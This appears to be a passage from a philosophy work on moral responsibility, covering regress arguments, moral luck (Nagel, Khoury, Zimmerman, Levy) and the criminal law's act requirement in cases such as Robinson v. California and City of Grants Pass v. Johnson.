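Aristotle and FitzPatrick trace vice back to choices, and Hume traces choices back to character. Galen Strawson argues that responsibility cannot begin with either. In his view, people do what they do because of the way they are, so they are responsible for what they do only if they are responsible for the way they are. That would require them to have created themselves, which is impossible. Someone who tried to choose her own character would have to rely on values she already had, and she would be responsible for the choice only if she had chosen those values too, on the basis of still earlier ones.

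*Moral Responsibility and Foundationalism* turns this argument into a dilemma based on two requirements. The connection requirement is that a person is responsible for a choice only if it came from her character and she is responsible for that character. Otherwise the choice is not really hers. The control requirement is that she is responsible for her character only if she brought it about by a choice for which she is responsible. Otherwise it is just something she was given. Together, the requirements create an endless regress of choices and characters. An endless series can't create responsibility, just as things valuable only as means can't have value if nothing is valuable in itself. So responsibility would have to begin with either a choice or a character.

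According to this argument, responsibility can't begin with a choice. If the choice did not come from the person's character, it might as well be random. If it came from a character the person is not responsible for, it only turned existing desires and beliefs into an intention, as a computer program computes what follows from its stored preferences.

*Moral Responsibility and Foundationalism* argues that responsibility also cannot begin with a character that nobody chose. In a case taken from Derk Pereboom, Dr Frankenstein creates a monster with a complete psychology. The monster is sane, responds to some reasons, and approves of its own desires. Immediately after its creation, it kills a little girl because it enjoys doing so. The paper holds that the monster is not responsible, because it had no control over what it was like. Some philosophers would say that it becomes responsible once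 it has had time to reflect on its character and accept it. But accepting one's character is a choice, so this makes responsibility begin with a choice after all. The paper concludes that nobody is responsible for anything.

Robert Kane tries to stop the regress by appealing to the past choices that formed a person's character. Timpe quotes his discussion of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand" and added that he could do no other. Kane thinks Luther could be responsible for this stand even if his character left him no alternative, provided he could have chosen otherwise on some of the earlier occasions that formed his character. The dilemma also applies to those earlier choices. If Luther's character at the time did not settle what he chose, it is hard to say why the choice was his. If it did, we have to ask where that character came from.

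A defender of the act principle can reply better by rejecting half of the connection requirement. A person's choice should come from her character if it is to be hers, but that doesn't mean she must be responsible for that character. When Potter decides to ruin a family, the decision is his because it expresses his values, and he controls it because he could refrain if he saw reason to. The comparison with a computer does little to show that more is needed, since a program does not consider whether its preferences are worth acting on. Attributionists can instead reject the control requirement and say that a person can be blamed for a bad character even if it did not result from her choices.

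The monster is a problem for both replies. It chose to kill the girl, and the choice expressed its character. Anyone who excuses it has to explain how it differs from Potter, whose father formed much of his character, though more slowly than Dr Frankenstein formed the monster's. One difference is that Potter has spent decades among people who gave him reasons to change, while the monster has had no time to hear any. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it makes responsibility for a vicious character depend on what a person has done since acquiring it, or on whether he has had to respond to anyone else's reasons since then.

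Rosen's thought that children become responsible by degrees suggests another way out of the dilemma, which is to do without a foundation. A small child's choices and whatever settled character she has depend little on each other. As she gets older, they come to depend on each other more, and she becomes more responsible for both. At 15, Jeff was partly responsible both for his plan and for the character that led him to it, even if nobody could name the choice or trait with which his responsibility began.

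## Whether the case against mental states also excludes outward acts

People who exclude beliefs, feelings and traits from direct blame usually do so because we lack control over them. But we do not fully control our outward acts either. A man can shoot someone dead only if his gun works, his hand is steady and nothing blocks the bullet. Even raising an arm depends on nerves and muscles, and a woman who lost the use of her arm overnight finds out only when she tries to move it.

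If incomplete control is enough to exclude states of mind, it seems to exclude these outward acts too. People could then be directly to blame only for inner acts, such as choosing or trying, which are themselves mental.

### Abelard on consent

Peter Abelard reached a position like this in his *Ethics*, which he finished around 1138. Tweedale (1998) explains in *Abelard, Peter (1079–1142)* that Abelard thought sin depends entirely on whether a person's intentions show contempt for the good, not on her desires or on whether she carries out the deed. Abelard calls the decisive step consent. A person consents to something forbidden when she does not draw back from it and is fully ready to do it if she gets the chance.

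On Abelard's view, a vice only inclines someone to consent, so a man prone to anger who keeps his temper has not sinned. Sin does not require a bad desire either. In an example Abelard takes from Augustine, a servant who wants only to save his own life kills his bloodthirsty master. The servant still consents to the killing, and the deed itself adds nothing to his guilt. Abelard writes in *On Sin* that an action "does not bear anything good in itself". We call the same action good on one occasion and bad on another because the agent's intention has changed. In 1140 the Council of Sens condemned Abelard for suggesting that actions are morally indifferent.

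Abelard also comes close to the volitionists on ignorance. He describes sin as contempt for God, or as consenting to what one believes one should not consent to. People who persecuted Christian martyrs because they thought it pleased God did not sin in this sense, and he denies that their ignorance was itself a sin. He sees that this makes it hard to explain why Jesus asked God to forgive his executioners, who did not know what they were doing, since forgiveness seems to require a fault. Abelard answers that such people may still be liable to punishment, and that God can spare them it. A modern volitionist could hardly agree, because according to the fairness argument it is wrong to punish people who are not at fault.

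It is unclear whether consent is an act. Deciding to poison an uncle is an act, but Abelard's definition of consent also covers being ready to act, and a man may be ready to poison his uncle for months while he waits for a chance. If he is directly to blame for still being ready, he is directly to blame for a state. A defender of the act principle would have to say that he is to blame for the decision, and perhaps also for failing to give up the plan.

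### How luck shrinks agency

An argument in Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1976) threatens even consent. Nagel starts from the intuitive idea that we cannot morally assess people for what is due to factors beyond their control. If we apply this idea consistently, we can assess people for less and less.

1. **Results.** A driver neglects to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver is just as careless, but no child appears. Neither controlled whether a child would be there, so we can blame the first only for the carelessness they share.
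2. **Circumstances.** A man who became a concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. He did not control which choices he would face.
3. **Temperament.** How someone responds to a choice depends partly on whether he is timid, cold or greedy, and this is largely a matter of how he was born and brought up.
4. **Causes.** Whatever remains of his choice has causes of its own, which he did not control either.

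Nagel concludes that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink to "an extensionless point". Moving blame from deeds to decisions doesn't prevent this. He cites Joel Feinberg's observation that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision just as an object can deflect a bullet.

Nagel thinks that the ordinary idea of responsibility conflicts with itself, but he does not conclude that nobody is ever to blame. He thinks we go back to judging people as soon as we stop thinking about the argument. For example, we still condemn an envious man even if he congratulates his rivals warmly and does nothing to spoil their success. But Nagel also writes that a person "can be morally responsible only for what he does", and adds that what someone does results from a great deal that he does not do. The act principle is therefore part of the paradox. Anyone who defends it by appealing to control needs a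 reason to stop discounting what people do not control before there is nothing left for them to be responsible for.

### The assassin and the bird

Khoury proposes that people are responsible only for what is in their minds. He holds that a person's responsibility depends only on her mental states at the time of action, and concludes that nobody is responsible for the consequences of what they do. His main example is a pair of assassins. Lee aims at his victim, pulls the trigger and kills him. Harvey aims and fires in exactly the same way and the same frame of mind, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Khoury finds it obvious that they are equally blameworthy, and for the same reasons.

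Khoury denies that Lee is responsible for a death, though it is natural to think that Lee is and Harvey is not. If that were so, Khoury argues, what people are responsible for would make no difference to how blameworthy they are, and he thinks it must make a difference.

Khoury gives a similar argument about knowledge. Dan dislikes Kevin, who gets very anxious at social events, so he tells Kevin about a party to upset him. Dan may know that this will make Kevin anxious, he may believe it without good grounds and happen to be right, or he may be wrong because Kevin has started taking medication for anxiety. Khoury thinks Dan is equally blameworthy in all three versions. Rosen used the poisoner Dorfman to show that blame requires true belief rather than knowledge, and Khoury argues that the belief need not be true either. Khoury does not require Dan to believe that he is doing wrong, because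 he also takes into account what a person *ought* to have believed.

Khoury's conclusions rest on the principle that a person is responsible only for the things that make her responsible. This principle removes the distinction between the object of blame and its ground. If a man's enjoyment of his sister's worry makes his refusal to lend her money blameworthy, the enjoyment is part of what his sister may blame him for. Khoury therefore describes blameworthy acts as including the agent's aim and motive, such as trying to kill a child for malicious reasons.

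The principle also leaves no room for derivative responsibility, which most philosophers think we need to explain cases like the man who takes a drug and wrecks his hotel room. Khoury (2020), in *Responsibility, Tracing, and Consequences*, replies to the objection that views like his cannot explain such cases. He argues that if nobody is responsible for consequences, we need only explain why the man is to blame for taking the drug, and his state of mind when he took it can explain that.

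Khoury thinks the object of responsibility is something mental, but he limits it to the agent's mind at the time of an action. This limit is hard to justify on his own principles. He thinks that a person's quality of will depends on what she cares about, and that resentment and gratitude are ways of caring about what other people care about. But people also care about things when they are not acting. If malice is part of what makes a man blameworthy when he shoots, Adams could ask why it did not already make him blameworthy the day before. Khoury could consistently answer that malice makes someone blameworthy only in combination with an attempt, but that answer assumes much of what the act principle says.

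### Whether trying is safe from luck

In a 2018 paper, Khoury defines the inner part of an action, which he calls a willing, as what remains once we take away all the action's results, including the movement of the body. He imagines that every agent has a mental twin whose brain is in a vat. The twin has the same experiences and thinks she is moving her limbs, but she has none. If luck in results makes no difference to blame, the twin is as blameworthy as the person with a body, so both must be to blame only for what they share.

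Coffman (2021), in *Blameworthiness, Willings, and Practical Decisions*, agrees that this rules out direct blame for bodily acts, but argues that it also rules out direct blame for willings. He takes a willing to be the beginning of an attempt. Suppose a man intends to kill someone right away, but a neurosurgeon has secretly altered his brain so that the intention never sets off an attempt. This man seems no less blameworthy than a man with the same intention whose brain works normally. If the bird makes no difference, the surgery shouldn't either, and it is then only luck that one man has a willing and the other doesn't.

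Coffman thinks we can be directly to blame for a decision. A man who has made up his mind to kill an enemy is at least slightly more blameworthy than if he were still undecided. This is plausible, and it suits the act principle, since deciding is an act. But Coffman does not claim that we can be to blame only for decisions, and notes that people often act without making one. A man who snaps at a waiter, for example, may never have wondered whether to do it. If we reject blame for both the outward insult and the start of the attempt, the only things left to blame him for seem to be his intention or his contempt, which are both states.

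*Moral Responsibility in a Vat* rejects the argument at an earlier stage, replying that Khoury does not adequately account for the positions of everyone relevant to the moral evaluation of an act. One obvious position is the victim's. Lee's victim died, and the victim's family have a complaint against Lee that Harvey's intended victim does not have against Harvey. But the family could have this complaint even if Lee is no more blameworthy than Harvey.

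### Blameworthy for nothing in particular

Zimmerman agrees that the two assassins are equally blameworthy but still thinks a successful assassin is to blame for a death. In "Taking Luck Seriously" (2002), he distinguishes the degree of someone's responsibility, or how praiseworthy or blameworthy she is, from its scope, the range of things she is responsible for. Lee's responsibility has a wider scope than Harvey's, but not a greater degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Luck*, some philosophers regard luck in scope as harmless, because it leaves people equally to blame.

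In a 2023 paper, Tiffany lists several claims that are hard to combine with this: that people are blameworthy for what they do, that how much blame they deserve for a wrong depends on how responsible they are for it and how wrong it is, and that one wrong can be worse than another even if only luck kept the second agent from causing the harm he intended. Together these claims suggest that Lee deserves more blame than Harvey. Khoury avoids this result by denying that Lee is to blame for the killing, and Zimmerman by denying that being to blame for something worse makes a person more blameworthy.

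Zimmerman then applies the distinction to luck in circumstances. Khoury's handbook chapter, also called *Moral Luck*, includes Judith Thomson's example of two equally corrupt judges. Only one is offered a bribe, and he takes it. Zimmerman holds that the two are equally blameworthy if the other would freely have taken it too. On his view, the second judge is blameworthy because of what he would have done, though there is nothing he is blameworthy *for*, since he has neither taken a bribe nor decided to take one.

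Zimmerman makes the same point about an assassin who sneezes just as he is about to decide to shoot. If the bird does not reduce an assassin's culpability, Zimmerman cannot see how the sneeze could. Coffman replies that the man who sneezed is still undecided and might yet decide not to shoot. This reply works if his decision was still open, but not if he would certainly have decided to shoot.

The table shows what each philosopher's view implies about the assassins. Some entries are inferences, because none of the three discusses every case in these terms.

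| What happens | Khoury | Coffman | Zimmerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| He decides to shoot and kills his victim | To blame for the willing | To blame for the decision | To blame for the decision, the attempt and the death |
| A bird stops the bullet | To blame for the willing | To blame for the decision | To blame for the decision and the attempt, and equally blameworthy |
| He decides, but altered brain tissue prevents any attempt | No willing to blame him for | To blame for the decision | To blame for the decision, and equally blameworthy |
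| He sneezes before deciding | No willing to blame him for | No decision to blame him for yet | To blame for nothing, but equally blameworthy if he would have shot |

The second judge is not a counterexample to the act principle, since he is not to blame for anything. But Zimmerman also says that degree "counts for everything, scope for nothing". If he is right, the act principle matters little, because it concerns only scope, or what people are blameworthy for. A man who is not blameworthy *for* his contempt might still be as blameworthy as someone who acted on such contempt, because he would have done the same given the chance.

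The view is also hard to reconcile with Zimmerman's claim that all blameworthiness is rooted in knowing wrongdoing, since the second judge has not knowingly done anything wrong. Zimmerman could restrict the claim to the scope of responsibility, so that whatever a person is to blame *for* must trace back to a knowing wrong. The two views would then be consistent, but we could no longer use the claim to determine how blameworthy anyone is. Ignorance might remove an act from the scope of a person's responsibility and still leave her just as blameworthy as before.

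Alternatively, he could extend the claim to include knowing wrongs that people *would* have committed. Ignorance would then excuse far less often. If the surgeon never thought of asking for a reminder, we would have to consider whether she would have been too embarrassed to ask if she had. A slaveholder who did not know that slavery was wrong could be fully blameworthy if he would have kept his slaves anyway. Volitionists usually expect to find fewer blameworthy people than we ordinarily do, but the extended claim could lead them to find more.

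There may be no limit to this, since for nearly any wrong act, there are circumstances in which a given person would freely have done it. Khoury points out that nearly everyone would then be both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy. The librarian whose cowardice never shows would be as blameworthy as a father who left his children in a fire. We could avoid this by considering only what someone would do with his actual character, but character is also partly a matter of luck, and Zimmerman wants to discount that luck too. What a man would have done with another temperament and upbringing tells us very little about *him*, which is a good reason to think that Zimmerman has taken the argument too far.

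### Levy on luck and akrasia

In *Hard Luck* (2011), Levy draws the sceptical conclusion that luck leaves nobody morally responsible. Even the akratic acts at which the regress argument ends are not blameworthy in his view. Take the surgeon who judged that she ought to ask a colleague for a reminder, but found it embarrassing and didn't ask. We can explain this in several ways:

- She talked herself out of her judgement at the last moment. In that case she was ignorant after all.
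- She kept her judgement, but she is so easily embarrassed that she was always going to give in. That is due to genes and upbringing, which she did not choose.
- Her embarrassment and her resolve were evenly matched. In that case some small thing, such as a better night's sleep, would have led her to ask.

She might have worked on her shyness years ago, but whether she did would have depended on the same kinds of luck. Luck in a person's character affects the choices that her character settles, and when her character leaves a choice open, luck at the moment of choice affects it. Levy calls this combination the luck pincer.

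If Levy is right, nothing can be an object of original responsibility, so the act principle is only vacuously true. His argument gives no reason to treat acts, rather than states of mind, as objects of blame, because the surgeon's decision depends on luck as much as the ungrateful man's resentment does.

The usual reply is that responsibility requires some control, but not complete control. Patrick Beach defends a version of this reply in a 2012 dissertation, *Moral Luck*. Beach accepts that a person's character determines which options are open to her and that she did not choose this range, but argues that she still controls which option she takes. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a suitable kind of control, guidance control, which a person has when her act comes from a process that is her own and that responds at least moderately well to reasons. The surgeon seems to have had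 guidance control, since she would presumably have asked for the reminder if she had thought the risk to her patient was greater, and nobody stopped her from asking.

Nagel considers a similar reply and objects that it does not explain why the argument from luck seems so natural. When we learn of another way a person lacked control, we often feel she is less to blame. This may be because the familiar excuses involve luck that prevents a person's choice from making a difference. Someone who falls on a stranger because the bus braked could not have avoided it by choosing to. The surgeon's upbringing made it harder for her to ask, but she would still have asked if she had chosen to. This explanation works well for the surgeon, but it leaves open how hard a choice can become before it is no longer fair to expect it.

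If incomplete control is enough, outward acts can be objects of blame. In his actual circumstances, Lee would kill his victim if he fully tried and would not if he didn't, so the killing passes Adams's test of direct voluntary control, even though a bird might have intervened. Lee can therefore be responsible for a killing, and Harvey only for an attempt. To allow for the sense that they are also equally guilty, Rolffs distinguishes internal responsibility, which applies only to factors within the agent, from external responsibility, which applies to acts and their outcomes. Each kind has its own scope and degree, so Lee and Harvey could be equally responsible internally but not externally.

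Anyone who defends outward acts in this way can no longer argue that we cannot be directly to blame for beliefs and feelings because our control over them is incomplete, since our control over shooting someone is incomplete too. To exclude states of mind, they have to argue instead that these differ in kind from acts, because people shoot by choosing to but do not believe or resent by choosing to. Hieronymi and Angela Smith accept that difference but deny that it determines what people can be blamed for.

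## The requirement of an act in criminal law

Criminal law comes closer than any other institution to treating the difference between acts and states of mind as decisive. In the United States, a prosecutor who proves only that a man hates his neighbour and would like to kill him has not proved a crime. The legal requirement of an act seems to support the act principle, but it differs from the principle in several ways, and some of the reasons for it have nothing to do with who deserves blame.

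### What the Model Penal Code requires

The best-known version of the rule is in the *Model Penal Code*, a set of model statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. Under section 2.01, a person is guilty of an offence only if his liability rests at least partly on a voluntary act or on his failure to do something he was physically able to do. According to *§ 9.02 Voluntary Act*, part of a legal treatise, few statutes defining particular crimes mention this requirement, but modern courts usually treat it as implicit.

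The Code defines an act as a bodily movement. Deciding to poison an uncle is therefore not an act in the legal sense, though most defenders of the act principle would count it as one. The movement must also be voluntary, which rules out reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis. Habitual movements can be voluntary, as when a driver changes gear without thinking about it.

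To meet the act requirement, a person's conduct only has to include a voluntary act. A driver who hits a pedestrian during a seizure is not moving voluntarily, but he acted voluntarily when he set off. If he knew he was prone to seizures, a prosecutor can base a case on the fact that he drove at all, much as a philosopher might trace his blame for the collision to his choice to drive.

A person can be guilty of an offence by omission only if the statute defining the offence makes an omission sufficient or another law imposes a duty to act. A father who lets his child drown can be guilty of homicide, but a stranger who watches from the bank usually can't. Most people would blame the stranger too, so the law punishes far fewer omissions than people condemn. The only ability section 2.01 requires is the physical ability to perform the omitted act. A father who forgets that his daughter is in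 the bath is physically able to lift her out, so whether he is guilty depends on separate rules about his state of mind.

Possession fits the rule less easily, because having heroin in a drawer is not a movement. The Code still counts possession as an act if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or knew she had it for long enough to get rid of it. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of terms*, includes possession in the definition of a "voluntary act". This is a fairly harmless fiction, because a woman who knowingly keeps heroin has either acquired it or failed to throw it away. If a friend hid it in her drawer without telling her, she has a defence.

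### Addiction and drunkenness

California law made it a crime either to use narcotics or to "be addicted to" them, with a minimum of 90 days in jail. Lawrence Robinson was tried under this law after a Los Angeles police officer saw scars, a scab and what looked like needle marks on his arms. The judge told the jury that addiction was "a status or condition and not an act", and that they could convict Robinson of it without finding that he had used drugs in Los Angeles. They found him guilty, but the verdict did not show whether it was for using drugs or for being an addict.

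In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction by six votes to two, holding that imprisoning someone merely for being an addict violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments.

Justice Stewart's majority opinion allows two explanations of this result. He called addiction an illness that people may contract involuntarily, and wrote that even one day in prison would be cruel and unusual punishment for having a common cold. This suggests that a state may not punish people for what they cannot help. But he also stressed that the statute did not require Robinson to have done anything in California. Justice Harlan, who was not prepared to say that addiction had to count as an illness, relied on the lack of a required act. He thought the jury instructions allowed punishment for "a bare desire to commit a criminal act".

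The two explanations led to different conclusions in the case of Leroy Powell, who shined shoes in a Texas tavern and spent his earnings on wine. Courts had convicted him of public drunkenness about 100 times since 1949. After another arrest in 1966, a county judge found that Powell drank and appeared in public under a compulsion, but still fined him $50. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four in *Powell v. Texas* (1968).

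Justice Marshall, writing for four of the five justices who upheld the conviction, held that Texas had punished Powell for being drunk in public on a particular occasion, not for being an alcoholic. He read *Robinson* as requiring an act but leaving open whether a state may punish an act that someone is compelled to perform. Justice Fortas, writing for the four dissenters, thought *Robinson* protected anyone in "a condition he is powerless to change", including Powell.

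Justice White cast the deciding vote against Powell but shared much of the dissenters' reasoning. He thought that if a state may not punish an irresistible urge to take drugs, it may not punish giving in to that urge either. Punishing only the second, he reasoned, would be like punishing people for "running a fever" but not for having flu. He voted to uphold the conviction because Powell had a home and had not shown that he could not stay off the streets that night.

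Justice Black, who joined Marshall, gave a good reason to think that *Robinson* was about acts rather than control. The decision protects even addicts who became addicted voluntarily, and most people can avoid or quickly cure a cold if they have to. If lack of control were the only objection to punishment, a state could punish people who had brought their condition on themselves.

Black's point also shows that the legal rule differs from the act principle. Under the act principle, an addict can be derivatively to blame for his addiction if he is to blame for the drug use that caused it. But *Robinson* lets California punish him for using the drugs and not for the addiction. The legal rule is therefore closer to the blanket principle, on which only acts and omissions can be objects of responsibility at all.

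### Sleeping outside

Samuel Carter McMorris, the lawyer who argued Robinson's appeal, thought the decision should also protect people from punishment for acts that result from addiction. In *Can we punish for the acts of addiction?*, McMorris (1970) predicted that the courts were moving in this direction. The Supreme Court has since refused to extend the decision in this way, in a case about homelessness.

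Grants Pass, a city of about 38,000 people in Oregon, has roughly 600 homeless residents and far fewer shelter beds. Its ordinances forbid anyone to put down bedding on public property "for the purpose of maintaining a temporary place to live". Fines start at $295, and people who keep returning to a park after the city has banned them can be jailed for up to 30 days. In *City of Grants Pass, Oregon v. Johnson* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that enforcing such laws is not cruel and unusual punishment.

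Justice Gorsuch's main reason was that the constitutional ban concerns kinds of punishment, not what a state may make a crime. He did not overrule *Robinson* but confined it to laws that punish a "mere status". He wrote that the ordinances forbid actions and apply equally to a homeless person, a backpacker and a student camping out in protest. Justice Thomas agreed, but added that *Robinson* was wrongly decided and that the Court should correct the error in a suitable future case.

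Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the forbidden conduct defines the status, because homeless people have nowhere to sleep but outside and everyone has to sleep. Police officers had testified that someone who brought a sleeping bag to look at the stars would not be breaking the law, and the deputy chief knew of nobody with a home who had been ticketed for illegal camping. She argued that, on the majority's reasoning, California could have saved its law against addiction by making it a crime to be "an addict and breathing".

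Her example is extreme, since Grants Pass has reasons to regulate camping and no city has a reason to prevent breathing. But it exposes a weakness in any rule that requires only an act, because lawmakers can nearly always find some act that people in a given condition can't avoid for long. Gorsuch answered that such people may have other defences, such as necessity, and that legislatures should decide when someone who breaks the law is not morally to blame. His answer leaves open whether a woman who sleeps in a park because she has nowhere else to go deserves any blame.

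### The parents who thought it was a toothache

Unlike Powell and the campers in Grants Pass, who had some idea of what they were doing, the defendants in the Washington Court of Appeals' *State v. Williams* (1971) did not know that a child in their care was dying. Walter Williams was 24 and had left school after the sixth grade. His wife, Bernice, was 20. Her 17-month-old son died on September 12, 1968, after an abscessed tooth led to gangrene and pneumonia. The couple had given him aspirin but had not taken him to a doctor.

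According to Study Buddy Pro's *State v. Williams*, a summary for law students, the two defendants loved the boy, thought he had a toothache, and did not think toothaches were dangerous. They also feared what the welfare department would do if they took him to hospital. The trial court convicted them of manslaughter, and the Washington Court of Appeals upheld the convictions. It held that parents have a common-law duty to provide medical care, and that ordinary negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonably prudent person would take, was enough for manslaughter under the state's statute.

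The *Model Penal Code* is more lenient. It counts a person as negligent only if he should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and his failure to perceive it was a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. When a statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, meaning that the person consciously disregarded such a risk. It therefore allows punishment for unwitting wrongs only when a legislature has specifically provided for it.

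Washington punished the couple for an omission, and their unreasonable ignorance was part of the ground for the punishment. Suppose they had been just as mistaken about the boy's illness but had taken him to a clinic for a vaccination, and the doctor there had noticed his cheek and treated him in time. They would have committed no crime, so the object of the punishment was their failure to get him treated. Their ignorance had to be unreasonable because the same failure would have been innocent if no ordinary parent could have seen that he was in danger.

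Clarke thinks blame works this way in the case of Carol, who forgot to turn off the hot plate. To blame the Williamses, a volitionist would have to find a moment when they believed they ought to take the boy to a doctor. Their fear of the welfare department suggests that they considered it and decided against it, but apparently they thought he had only a toothache. If they suspected something worse and put the thought out of their minds, a volitionist might be able to blame them for that, but nothing in the summary suggests that they did.

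The convictions show that a legal system can punish people for unwitting omissions, but they don't show that the Williamses were morally to blame. In a 1961 essay on negligence, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that courts should ask two questions: whether a reasonable person would have taken the precaution, and whether the defendant, given his capacities, could have taken it. A test of ordinary prudence addresses only the first question. If the Williamses were unable to recognise how ill the child was, even a capacitarian should say that they did not deserve their convictions.

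Under the Code, a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires, but not knowing that something is a crime is usually no defence. This resembles Alvarez and Littlejohn's view that only factual ignorance excuses, but it gives their view little support, because a state has a practical reason to reject ignorance of the law as a defence. Allowing it would reward people for not finding out what the law is. Many crimes, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, are also wrong mainly because there is a law against them.

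### Control or an act

In *Rethinking the Act Requirement* (2007), Husak remarks that legal theorists seldom acknowledge how deeply they disagree about basic questions concerning the act requirement. In his earlier book *Philosophy of Criminal Law* (1987), he argued that justice really requires control. On this view, people should not be liable for a state of affairs that they could not have prevented. If it is an act, they must have been able to refrain from it, and if it is an intention, they must have been able not to have it.

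Husak's principle explains both the act requirement and its exceptions. It excuses a sleepwalker because he can't control his movements. It also allows liability for a father who lets his child drown and a woman who keeps heroin, though neither has to move. A defender of the act requirement has to add separate clauses for omissions and possession.

Australian law suggests that Husak's approach is workable. According to *Division 4 Physical elements*, the Attorney-General's Department's guide to that part of the federal criminal code, "conduct" can be an act, an omission or a "state of affairs". Under the code, a state of affairs is voluntary only if the person can control it. A country can therefore drop the requirement of an act without punishing people for what they can't help.

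Michael Moore defends the act requirement in *Act and Crime* (1993). He takes an act to be a bodily movement caused by a volition, and thinks that laws against possession really punish people for acquiring something or failing to get rid of it. He accepts that omissions are a genuine exception, because he regards an omission as the absence of an act, but he thinks the exception should be narrow for moral reasons. Unlike a killer, he argues, someone who fails to save a child does not make the world worse, and a duty to help others restricts people's freedom more than a duty not to harm them. Moore would punish an omission only when it is so wrong that the injustice of leaving it unpunished outweighs this loss of freedom, as may be the case when a parent lets a child die.

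Moore can easily explain why the law ignores thoughts that people could control. A man who spends his evenings savouring plans for revenge could think about something else, so Husak's principle does not rule out punishing him. Husak can reasonably reply that other principles, such as respect for privacy, rule it out, but then control alone can't replace the act requirement.

If Husak is right, criminal law gives little support to a moral principle about acts as such. But his view does not show that Adams is right either, because unjust anger is not under a person's control by Adams's own test. Husak's view could help Rudy if being able to remember something counts as having control over whether one remembers it, which volitionists dispute.

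### What the state's reasons imply about blame

In *Powell*, Justice Black admitted that the reasons for requiring an act are "difficult to spell out". One reason he gave is that evidence of what someone is inclined to do is unreliable and hard to rebut, so requiring a specific act protects people from false charges. This is a strong reason for courts to require an act, but it does not affect whether anyone is blameworthy. A man may know that he despises his sister-in-law even if nobody could prove it. If difficulty of proof did count against moral blame, it would also be a problem for volitionists, since Rosen himself argues that we can hardly ever tell whether a wrong was akratic.

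Privacy and the danger of abuse are also mainly reasons for limiting the state. To punish envy, the police would have to read diaries and question friends, and a government that could punish disloyal thoughts would soon accuse its opponents of having them. A law against a status is also dangerous because the offence lasts as long as the condition does. Under the trial judge's instructions in *Robinson*, the police can arrest the person "at any time before he reforms". A sister who resents her brother's contempt has no such power over him. Adams, who also opposes punishing people for their feelings, can accept all of this.

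The need for fair warning has more bearing on morality. People can avoid prison under a law against theft by not stealing, but they could not be sure of avoiding it if envy were a crime. The fairness argument is strongest here, because the burden is prison rather than somebody's resentment. It matters more to Zimmerman than to Adams, because Zimmerman originally had in mind the blameworthiness that supposedly justifies punishment.

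Black's other reason was that without any conduct it is hard to tell a daydream from a fixed intention. He quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who thought there can hardly be anyone "who has never thought evil". This is partly another point about proof, but the two states also differ morally. A woman who imagines pushing her boss down the stairs may have no wish to hurt him, and it would be unreasonable to blame her as if she did. Adams and Angela Smith can accept this, because they blame people for attitudes that reflect how they regard others, and a passing fantasy may not. The distinction is between two states of mind, so it does not support a principle that excludes all states of mind.

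Someone who intends a crime can also still change his mind. If the law punished him as soon as he formed the intention, he would have less reason to give it up. Similarly, we might hesitate to blame a man fully for a moral wrong he may yet decide not to commit. But this applies only to mental states directed at a future act. A man who despises his sister-in-law may never intend to do anything about it, and if his contempt wrongs her, it already does so.
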